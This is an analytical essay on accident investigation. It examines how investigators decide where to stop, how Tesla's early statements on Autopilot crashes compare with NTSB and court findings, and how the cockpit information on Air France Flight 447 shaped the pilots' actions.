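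Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The rule that determines where, which is often unwritten, is called a stopping rule. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop when the information runs out, when they reach a familiar explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. Operator error fits the last two well, because everyone has made mistakes and an employer can retrain or dismiss the operator.

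An investigator of the Three Mile Island accident who stopped at the crew's decision to cut the cooling water would report an operator error. An investigator who asked why the crew did it would examine the instruments, and one who also asked why the crew trusted the instruments would examine the industry's training. All three accounts are true, but they differ in who should be responsible for preventing the next accident.

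In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. They found that each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and argued that the causes an investigation finds will reflect those assumptions. For example, if a form has a box for "procedure not followed" but none for "procedure impossible to follow", investigators will often find that a procedure was not followed. The argument is convincing, but the study did not test whether investigators with different manuals reach different conclusions about the same accident. The manuals also generally covered technology and organizations, not only operators.

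The same three researchers later interviewed 22 investigators in Sweden, which gave more direct evidence of when investigators stop looking for causes. They reported in 2010 that many investigations ended at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was already available. Stopping there is sensible for someone who has to produce recommendations by a deadline, but it also means that a report can omit a cause because it would be expensive to fix.

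The available evidence also points toward the operator. An airliner carries recorders that preserve what the pilots said and did, often to the second. A test car may have a camera pointed at the driver. The decision that left the pilot or driver with a poor warning may have been made years earlier in a meeting where nobody took notes, and any documents usually belong to the manufacturer. An investigator can therefore show that an operator looked away for five seconds but may be unable to show who decided that five seconds was acceptable. People can easily mistake this difference in evidence for a difference in responsibility. No experiment described here measures how often that happens, but it would affect even an investigator with no psychological bias.

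### Countermeasures

Telling people to ignore the outcome takes little effort but is unreliable. Fischhoff's students couldn't do it, and Aiyer's participants showed outcome bias even when they rejected it in principle. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. People who had already judged a scenario in hindsight gave the outcome a lower probability when they were then told to judge it in foresight. Instructions can evidently change people's estimates, but a lower estimate isn't necessarily the one they would have given without knowing the outcome.

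Having people explain how things could have gone differently seems to help more. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced but did not remove hindsight bias about the results of scientific studies. An investigator of Three Mile Island could write down what would have happened if the relief valve had closed. The crew would then have been right about what the high reading meant, and cutting back the water would probably have been correct.

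A safer method is to withhold the outcome from some of the people judging the accident. Investigators can give qualified operators the same readings and alarms in the order they appeared, stop before the accident, and ask what they would do next. The evidence for this method is indirect. It comes from experiments on hindsight and outcome bias, which compare people who were told of a bad outcome with people who were not. The method is also hard to use for a famous accident, because any qualified operator will recognize it.

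When people divide blame between a person and a machine, who appears in the account may matter more than what they know about the person's limits. In one of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests on the AI or ignored the results. Participants' ratings of the AI barely changed, but they judged the human user less harshly, especially when the user had given an innocent instruction. Beckers' participants, by contrast, knew that the driver was less able to react and still blamed the driver. Documenting the designers' decisions in a report may therefore do more to correct readers' judgments than only explaining the limits of human attention. It could also overcorrect, since participants were slightly more lenient even toward the user who had ordered the hacking.

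Investigators who are not deciding compensation, such as safety boards, can also describe what each party contributed without dividing blame into shares that add up to 100 percent. Nguyen's jurors needed such a total, so they had to give the AI's share to somebody.

Investigators can replace an unwritten stopping rule with a written one before the evidence comes in. For example, they could agree to continue past any operator error until they find a condition that someone other than the operator controlled, or can explain why there wasn't one. They could also request design, training and staffing records in the first week, along with the recordings, before anyone has a theory that makes those records seem irrelevant. This recommendation is based on the Swedish interviews and on how evidence gets lost, not on a controlled trial. A written rule would at least let readers see and dispute the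 choice of where to stop.

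## Testing what manufacturers say after a crash

When an automated car crashes, the manufacturer can often read the car's data before anyone else, so it is often the first to explain what happened. A safety board may take a year or two to publish its findings, and by then most people have decided who was at fault. The manufacturer's early account is worth checking line by line, because a company can mislead people with true statements as well as false ones. Tesla is a good test case because it has commented quickly on several crashes that investigators or courts later examined in detail.

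### The Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to supervise both. Where a left exit splits from the highway, the car steered into the paved triangle between the two roads and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died in hospital a few hours later.

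Bloomberg's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) lists by date three accounts of the crash that Tesla gave in less than three weeks. On March 27 the company said it had not yet retrieved the car's logs, and it blamed a damaged safety barrier for the severity of the crash. On March 30 it acknowledged that Autopilot had been on and described what Huang had failed to do. On April 10 it denied any moral or legal liability and said the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention.

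Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation and had agreed not to release information from it. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, reminded Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, of the agreement on April 6, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. The board removed Tesla as a party after the April 10 statement. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) said it did so because the statement was incomplete, offered analysis and speculated about the cause.

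Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because it could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year. It also accused the board of releasing partial information itself. Tesla's complaint about the delay was reasonable, since the board did not adopt its final report until February 2020, 23 months after the crash. But Tesla had published only its own selection of facts from the logs, not the logs themselves.

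Readers can check that selection against the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The table also draws on the Los Angeles Times (2018), which quoted more of the March 30 statement.

| What Tesla said | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| The damaged barrier made the crash worse (March 27) | Correct. Huang would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been repaired. |
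| Huang received "several visual and one audible" warnings earlier in the drive (March 30) | There were two visual warnings and one audible one, all at least 15 minutes before the crash. |
| The car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds (March 30) | Correct. Autosteer began steering toward the triangle 5.9 seconds before impact. |
| He had about five seconds and 150 meters of clear view but took no action (March 30) | Correct. In the last four seconds the car also sped up, and it gave no collision warning. |
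| He knew that Autopilot was unreliable at that spot (April 10) | Supported by a text message and by the car's record of two earlier swerves. |
| The crash could only have happened if he wasn't paying attention (April 10) | He was probably distracted by a phone game, but Autopilot's steering was also part of the probable cause. |

Most of Tesla's claims were accurate, and the company was right that Huang was distracted before anyone had examined his phone. The NTSB later found that a strategy game was open in the foreground when the car crashed. The phone had used data at a rate typical of online gaming for the previous 11 minutes, although the records could not show whether Huang was holding it. He had played on the way to work every day that week.

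Tesla's March 30 statement reported that Huang's hands were off the wheel for six seconds but omitted that Autopilot was steering him out of his lane during that time. As the car entered the triangle, it lost track of the vehicle it had been following, then accelerated from 62 mph toward the 75 mph that Huang had set. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not activate because Tesla had not designed them to recognize a crash cushion.

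The warnings are also weaker evidence against Huang than they seem. The car issued them as reminders to hold the wheel when its sensors detected no turning force from the driver's hands, and none of them concerned the barrier. In those conditions the software waited three minutes before giving the first reminder, so it allowed a driver to let go for much longer than six seconds. Bloomberg's *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (2018) reported from the board's preliminary findings that the car had detected Huang's hands for 34 seconds of the last minute. He may have been holding the wheel for some or all of the other 26 seconds, because the sensors could miss hands resting lightly on it.

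Huang's knowledge of the problem counts against both him and the car. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Logs show Autosteer pulling left that day, apparently near the same spot, and Huang correcting it within two seconds. They show a similar event in February. He therefore had good reason to watch the road there, and he could prevent a crash when he did. The swerves also show that the steering error had happened before. Tesla only hinted at this in its April 10 statement, which said that Huang had found Autopilot unreliable in that location.

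In its probable cause, the NTSB cited both Autopilot's steering, which it attributed to the system's limitations, and Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Tesla's claim that inattention was the "only way" the crash could have happened was wrong in that the crash required both inattention and the swerve.

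### Who holds the data

The NTSB could check Tesla's account because it obtained the logs, but getting them depends heavily on the manufacturer. Fortune (2018) reported shortly after the crash that Tesla stored its cars' data in a proprietary format that only the company could read, and that investigators also needed its cooperation to get the data cars sent back to Tesla. Ordinary event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash, were of limited use. Federal rules specified only 15 items for them to record, and the NTSB found that most recorders did not show whether a partial automation system was on.

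In a lawsuit over another crash, Tesla said it didn't have the data. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They wanted the data the car had recorded just before the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have it. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the plaintiffs then enlisted a hacker, known online as greentheonly, to decode a chip they had recovered from the car. According to the excerpt of the article published by FlowingData (2025), he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found the data, marked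 for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

Tesla later told the court that it had had the data. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, conceded that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, ITC.ua reports. The deletion mark doesn't show whether Tesla hid the data, since a computer may routinely clear its own copy of a file after uploading it. But the plaintiffs would not have learned any of this if they had accepted Tesla's first answer. They used the data to build a video reconstruction of what the car had detected, including pedestrians and their distances. This mattered because Tesla argued that an inattentive driver, not the technology, had caused the crash.

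In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault and McGee 67 percent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Because most of the $243 million total was meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate the victims, that figure can give the false impression that the jury mainly blamed the car.

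The appeal was still pending in July 2026. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed that month supporting Tesla. They asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they said Florida law required. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. They also argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation, but neither this argument nor the cap concerns what the car did.

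Few of these disputes reach a verdict. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start. It settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Both sides can have good reasons to settle, but when they do, no jury tests the company's account.

### What "not engaged" means in seconds

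Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot was on during the Mountain View crash. In other cases, a company may say that the system was off when the car crashed, which can be true even if the system created the danger.

NHTSA found an example of this when it examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It reported in June 2022 that, on average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A car at 60 mph travels 88 feet in a second. Few drivers could notice the change, look up and steer away in that time, so for practical purposes Autopilot was still driving when the cars crashed.

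The finding led some people to suspect that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could deny responsibility. NHTSA did not report evidence of that, and a system might well switch off when it detects a situation it can't handle. Switching off just before impact also wouldn't have kept a crash out of Tesla's own Autopilot crash statistics, which include any crash in which the system was on at any time in the last five seconds. NHTSA's findings also reflected badly on the drivers. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before the collision.

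The choice of a five-second window affects which crashes count. At Mountain View, the bad steering began 5.9 seconds before impact. If Huang had noticed, switched Autopilot off half a second later and still hit the barrier, a five-second rule would not have counted it as an Autopilot crash. NHTSA's crash reporting order, which uses 30 seconds, would have. But the longer window overcounts, because it also includes crashes in which a driver took over in good time and then made an unrelated mistake.

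Overriding Autopilot is also different from turning it off. When a driver using Autopilot presses the accelerator, the car goes faster than the set speed, and it slows down again when the driver lets go. Tesla argued in the Benavides case that McGee had overridden Autopilot in this way. If so, he was responsible for the speed, but the steering function could still have been on, and a driver might reasonably believe that the car was still monitoring the road for hazards.

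A driver's override sometimes explains nearly all of a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Her relatives said the driver had told police he had engaged Autopilot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, replied on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%". *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB's preliminary findings supported Elluswamy's account. The driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, and then pressed the pedal to the floor. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

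Tesla's early statement was therefore true, and the driver's reported statement may have been true too, because he had turned the system on before he overrode it. The preliminary findings do not explain why he pressed the pedal. He might have done it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or had a medical emergency, and each would call for a different remedy.

### Manuals and marketing

Manufacturers often answer criticism by pointing to their instructions, and Tesla had given plenty. The NTSB counted more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations in the Model X manual. Before using Autosteer for the first time, a driver had to accept an on-screen notice that Autosteer did not make the car autonomous. Each time the driver turned Autopilot on, the car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. A driver who plays a phone game despite these warnings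 is misusing the system, and it would be unfair to write about the Mountain View crash as if Tesla had told Huang he could relax.

Tesla's on-screen notice told drivers to use Autosteer on highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, but the software let them turn it on wherever it could detect lane markings. Asked about this by the NTSB, Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to a driver assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. It added that Autopilot was also safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. Tesla was thus defending its design by dismissing limits it had given drivers in its own instructions. Five other carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing to restrict their systems to suitable roads.

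In its first statement on the Mountain View crash, Tesla also promoted Autopilot, claiming that the US government had found it reduced crash rates by 40 percent. Some safety experts told reporters that this description of NHTSA's data was misleading. Even if the figure had been sound, an average over many cars could not show what happened in the March 23 crash.

Whether marketing misled a particular driver is a separate question. Huang's wife remembered that someone had told him to keep his hands on the wheel. He watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and knew it had steered toward that barrier before. He probably did not take the name "Autopilot" literally. More likely, he had grown used to a system that usually worked. The advertising might matter much more for a driver who had just bought or borrowed the car.

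Courts have not settled the general question either. In October 2026, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a federal appeals court had broken up a class action accusing Tesla of misleading buyers about its cars' self-driving abilities. Whether buyers can sue as a group is separate from whether the advertising was accurate, so a company that cited the ruling as proof of honest marketing would be overstating it.

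### What a conviction leaves out

A company may also point to a criminal case against the driver. On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people in it. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. The case was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a widely sold partial automation system.

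At a hearing in the case, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that nobody had used the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. The hand on the wheel is weak evidence in the driver's favor, because the NTSB had concluded from Mountain View and three other Tesla crashes that it is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. The lack of braking is stronger evidence against him, since a driver leaving a freeway should expect to slow down.

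The Gardena and Key Largo crashes happened in the same year. In both, a Model S on Autopilot ran a red light at high speed while the driver failed to stop it, and people outside the car died. In Gardena the driver bore the whole criminal penalty, whereas the jury in the Key Largo case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Differences in the evidence may explain some of this, but the two courts were also answering different questions. The Florida jury could divide fault between the driver and the company, while the California court had to decide only whether the driver had committed a crime. His conviction is good evidence that he drove badly, but it is not evidence that Autopilot was well designed, because nobody asked the court to decide that.

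### A checklist for company statements

The same questions apply to other manufacturers, such as an aircraft maker like Boeing or an AI company that blames a failure on user error.

1. Who holds the logs, and who else can read them? Find out whether the company has released the data or only described it, and whether investigators have taken their own copy from the machine. If the company says the data is missing, ask whether anyone has looked for it on both the machine and the company's servers.
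2. If the system was "not engaged", when did it stop, and why? Get the time in seconds before impact and compare it with the moment the danger began. Ask whether the operator turned the system off, overrode part of it or lost it without warning.
3. When was the last warning, and what was it about? "Earlier in the drive" could mean 20 seconds or two hours. A reminder to pay attention is also different from an alert about a specific hazard.
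4. Did the advertising, the manual and the software agree about where and how to use the system? If they didn't, look for evidence of what this operator had read, heard and experienced.
5. What is missing? For every sentence about what the operator did or failed to do, write down what the machine was doing in the same seconds. If the company's statement doesn't provide enough information to do this, ask for it.

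## Reconstructing what the operator knew: Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors for about a minute at most. The engines and controls still worked, but the pilots stalled the plane and kept it stalled until it hit the water. This summary makes the crash sound like incompetence, and both the airline and the manufacturer have blamed the pilots. To test that explanation, an investigator has to work out what the pilots knew at each moment.

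### Local rationality

This work rests on the principle of local rationality, which holds that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. The principle goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued in the 1950s that nobody has enough information or time to find the best possible choice, so people work with what they know and settle for something that seems good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. David Woods and colleagues applied the idea to people who run complex systems in *Behind Human Error* (1994), and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker built a method of investigation on it in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*.

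Dekker's argument is practical. Pilots don't go to work intending to crash, so if an action looks senseless, the investigator has probably missed something that the pilot saw, wanted or believed. The method comes down to four steps:

1. Build a timeline of what the machine and the operator did, using recordings where they exist.
2. Mark what the operator could see and hear at each moment. Leave out anything that was true but hidden, and don't assume that the operator noticed everything on display.
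3. Set out what the operator was trying to do, and what training and experience had taught them to expect.
4. Remove every sentence that says only what the operator should have done, and write down what they did instead.

The last step is the hardest to follow. "The crew failed to descend" describes something that didn't happen and doesn't explain why the crew climbed, even though it sounds like an explanation.

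### The last four minutes

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, draws on flight recorders recovered from the seabed in 2011. About eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain left the cockpit for a routine rest, with two copilots in charge. The junior copilot, aged 32, was flying. The captain had implicitly made him the relief captain, although he had 2,936 hours of experience and his senior colleague had 6,547.

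The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet among tropical storms. It measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could melt them. The speed readings dropped and stopped agreeing, so the computers rejected them and the autopilot disconnected.

The times below are in seconds after that moment.

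| Time | What the plane was doing | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flying level, then rolling right | Autopilot alarm | The junior copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 5–8 | Starting to climb | Two stall warnings, each under a second long | The senior copilot asked, "What is that?" |
| 11 | Climbing | False speeds and a list of faults | The senior copilot said, "we've lost the speeds" |
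| 20–35 | Climbing through about 37,000 feet | Correct speed on the left display from 31 seconds | The senior copilot told his colleague several times to descend; he lowered the nose, but not enough |
| 46 | Entering the stall | Continuous stall warning, then shaking | The junior copilot set full thrust and pulled the nose up |
| About 60 | Near its peak of 38,000 feet | Correct speed on all three displays | He kept pulling |
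| 97–100 | Falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped | The captain came back |
| About 130 | Still falling | The speeds and the stall warning returned | The junior copilot pushed the nose down |
| 263 | Hitting the sea | Ground proximity warnings for the last 11 seconds | |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At cruising speed and altitude, the stall warning was set to sound only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack, so there was little room for a steep climb.

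The junior copilot's inputs caused that climb, and any account of the crash has to include that fact. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without those inputs, the plane gradually rolled left but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

### What the cockpit showed

The most damaging fact for the crew is that a synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds and nobody mentioned it. This still counts against them, but the reconstruction shows why the warning was less convincing in the cockpit than it is in a written account.

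The ice that made the autopilot disconnect also cut short the first stall warnings a few seconds later. The computers adjusted the warning's threshold according to speed. When all three speed readings became falsely low, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped, although the real angle of attack was still above the correct threshold. The pilots therefore heard two fragments of a warning that should have lasted longer.

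Another alarm, a chime for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. It made the stall warning harder to pick out, but it also correctly signaled that the plane had left its cruising altitude, so it is evidence both for and against the crew.

The pilots received no message that their airspeed was unreliable. The central screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change in flight control law, and the crew had to work out what connected them. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The plane had no display for the angle of attack, the most important measurement.

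The flight director may have misled the junior copilot more directly. It is a pair of crossbars on the main display that guides a pilot toward a chosen flight path. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became invalid and reappeared when two of them agreed. By then, the system had switched from holding altitude to holding a rate of climb. Just before the continuous stall warning, it was directing him to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots should turn the flight director off, but neither copilot did.

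The stall warning stopped at 100 seconds for yet another reason. The plane was so deeply stalled that all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The designers had included this cutoff to prevent false alarms, since the angle sensors need enough airflow to work. About half a minute later, the junior copilot pushed the nose down, the speeds rose, and the warning came back.

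The stall warning may have discouraged the junior copilot from lowering the nose by sounding again when he did, but the evidence is weak. The BEA counted ten returns of the warning after the captain came back, and linked only two of them to the junior copilot's inputs. The cutoff also can't explain how the plane entered the stall, because the warning cut off only afterward. It matters more for understanding what the captain knew. He walked in just before the warning stopped and had not seen the climb. He found a plane falling fast with its nose up, two colleagues who said they had lost control, and no steady warning to indicate a stall.

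The crew did have some accurate information. The altimeters showed the climb, and the senior copilot noticed it, saying "according to all three you're climbing." The speed on the senior copilot's display was correct again after 31 seconds. He then switched his colleague's display to a different sensor, apparently to help. The original sensor was about to recover, so the junior copilot saw a false speed for longer than he would have without the switch.

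### What the pilots expected

The junior copilot had been worried about the storms and raised them with the captain several times. He wanted to climb above the clouds, but the captain neither agreed nor gave clear instructions. When the autopilot disconnected, the copilot may have started the climb he had been thinking about. The faulty probes also made his altimeter read about 330 feet too low, so he may have been trying to regain altitude he seemed to have lost.

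The junior copilot also had to fly a plane that handled differently. In its usual flight control law, the set of rules by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, an A330 won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. When the plane lost reliable airspeed readings, it switched to a backup law without that protection. The plane also rolled more directly in response to the stick, and his large corrections made it rock from side to side. He didn't need to pull harder to hold the nose up as the plane slowed, so the stick gave him little sense that he was losing speed.

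The senior copilot read out the change of law. The junior copilot may not have taken it in, or may not have understood that the plane could now stall. If so, this was mode confusion, in which an operator believes the automation is in a different mode from its actual one.

Both copilots had practiced for unreliable airspeed, but not under the conditions they faced on Flight 447. Each had done one A330 simulator exercise on it within the previous six months. In that exercise, the failure occurred shortly after takeoff, the plane stayed in its usual control law, and no fault messages appeared. Air France and Airbus chose that scenario because they considered a failure near the ground the most dangerous. Some Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

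Their stall training had also been at low altitude, and they had known the warning was coming. They had never practiced flying by hand at cruising altitude. At the time, the standard response to a stall warning included full thrust, which is much more useful near the ground than at 38,000 feet, where the engines have little power to spare. The junior copilot set full thrust, called TOGA, and seemed puzzled that it didn't help, asking, "I'm in TOGA, right?" The flight director was also guiding him toward a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, the angle given in the stall warning procedure for takeoff. He may have been following a procedure he remembered for a different part of the flight.

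Alternatively, he may have thought the plane was going too fast. Pilots learn in theory classes that flying too fast at high altitude can be as dangerous as flying too slowly, and that it can make the plane shake. Airbus had never encountered this high-speed shaking on an A330, even in test flights, but left this out of its training material. The junior copilot later said, "I have the impression we have speed," cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Those are sensible responses to excessive speed, and strong evidence that by then he believed the plane was going too fast.

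### What others knew about the probes

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. The BEA found no evidence that any crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In a partly overlapping set of 17 events, pilots often said that the stall warning had surprised them, and many had considered it inconsistent with the situation.

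Air France crews reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its flight data after the crash. Two of the nine captains wrote that the failure could be destabilizing. In November 2008 the airline sent its pilots a note describing the incidents, but the note didn't repeat the procedure. An internal safety review had found in 2006 that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills, and Air France had changed its training in response.

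The airline asked Airbus for a solution in the autumn of 2008. Airbus replied that a newer probe, developed to cope with heavy rain, was unlikely to do much better in ice crystals. Airbus changed its view in April 2009 after tests by the probe's manufacturer, and Air France decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, but the plane that crashed still had the old probes.

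Airbus had classified the loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, on the assumption that airlines trained their crews in the procedure for it. In March 2009, European regulators agreed that there was no need to make new probes mandatory. But crews weren't using the procedure, and its instructions were confusing. Pilots were supposed to carry out the first part from memory only if safety was at risk, and Airbus had told Air France that it was not at risk in cruise. The safety of the design therefore depended on a procedure that crews had little practice in using and some reason to think unnecessary.

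### Removing the "should have"

At the front of its report, the BEA lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five concern what the crew did or failed to do. These five are a good test of the fourth step because they can all be true and still explain very little.

| The BEA's wording, shortened | What the evidence adds |
|---|---|
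| The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure | Both copilots said the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. They had practiced it once on this type of plane, near the ground and without fault messages. Crews in the 13 earlier cases hadn't used it either. |
| The crew failed to diagnose the stall | Nobody mentioned the 54-second warning. The junior copilot set full thrust and held the nose up. Less than a minute later he said he thought the plane had speed, and cut the thrust. |

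The longer versions still include the pilots' mistakes, but they also identify an exercise, a warning and a theory lesson that somebody could change. Most of this is in the BEA's own analysis, and its 41 recommendations cover training, cockpit design and oversight as well as search and rescue. But few people read a 200-page report, so the list at the front has had more influence on how the public understands the crash.

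### How the courts changed their minds

The BEA does not assign blame, so French courts had to decide whether the companies were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. According to the trade magazine Airways, magistrates dismissed the case in 2019 for lack of evidence. The families appealed successfully, and the case went to trial, where even the prosecutors argued that a conviction was impossible. In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent but did not find that their negligence had caused the crash.

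The prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they then appealed against it. After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on May 21, 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and not properly informing airlines' crews, and Air France for its training and for not adequately informing its pilots.

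Both courts found fault with the companies, so they disagreed mainly about causation. The 2023 court could not establish that the companies' negligence caused the deaths, because the pilots' actions came in between. Sylvie Madec, the presiding judge in the appeal, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, the pilots made their mistakes partly because nobody had prepared them, so the mistakes resulted from the companies' negligence and did not break the link between it and the crash.

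That reasoning is close to local rationality, but it also has to show that better training would have prevented the pilot's action, not just that poor training helps explain it. The 13 earlier crews are the best evidence for the acquittal, because they had the same kind of failure, mostly ignored the same procedure and landed safely. The best answer to that evidence is that a hazard can cause an accident even if most crews survive it. If one crew in 20 or 30 reacts badly to a surprise that the manufacturer and airline know will recur, another bad reaction is predictable, even though nobody can say which crew it will be.

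"Solely" is harder to defend as a description of events, since the plane would have stayed near its altitude if the junior copilot had done nothing. It makes more sense as a judgment about responsibility. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but Madec said that the crew had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them". The victims' association welcomed this as the pilots' rehabilitation. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters story, contrasts the judgment with a BEA report that "focused mainly on the actions of pilots". That description is fair to the BEA's list of events but less fair to its analysis.

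Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier position. This is true, but it shows only that the case was disputed. During the trial, Airbus had also emphasized what it saw as the crew's erratic behavior and poor decisions. The court will not reexamine the facts, but it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. The conviction is not final until this process ends, which lawyers told Reuters could take years.

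### Objections to the method

Explaining an action would amount to excusing it, as critics of local rationality worry, if the investigation stopped there. Knowing why the junior copilot pulled back on the stick doesn't settle whether a competent pilot would have done so, which investigators use the substitution test to judge. The BEA asked a similar question, and on the evidence the answer depends on the action. Other crews had also missed the procedure and doubted the stall warning, but the long climb was unusual. In the 13 earlier cases, crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents.

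A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM more closely resembled Flight 447. After the A330's probes iced over, its pilots also pulled up hard, and the nose reached 13 degrees. But they pushed it down firmly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. This suggests that other pilots might also have pulled up at first on Flight 447, but would not have held the nose up. The comparison is limited because the BEA could study only flights with enough data, and conditions differed between flights.

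A more serious objection is that a clever investigator can make any action seem reasonable, and an explanation that works equally well for opposite actions has little value. For example, the investigator can say that the junior copilot must have feared flying too fast when he cut the thrust, and must have been responding to the stall when he set full thrust.

Investigators should look for explanations that the evidence could prove wrong. The BEA considered whether the junior copilot had pulled back by accident because his seat was badly adjusted. Investigators examined the recovered seat and found that its position suited him. Recordings from before takeoff also showed that he could move the stick sideways without pulling it back. To test whether the flight director had influenced him, they recalculated the positions of its crossbars and compared them with his inputs. The match made this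 influence likely, at least after the continuous warning began, though he had started climbing before the bars indicated a climb.

Sometimes nobody knows why an operator acted as they did. The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, but not his continued pulling. It offered several possible explanations, including a focus on the rolling motion, the earlier plan to climb and mental overload, but did not choose among them. An investigator who either chose the most sympathetic explanation or blamed incompetence would be guessing.

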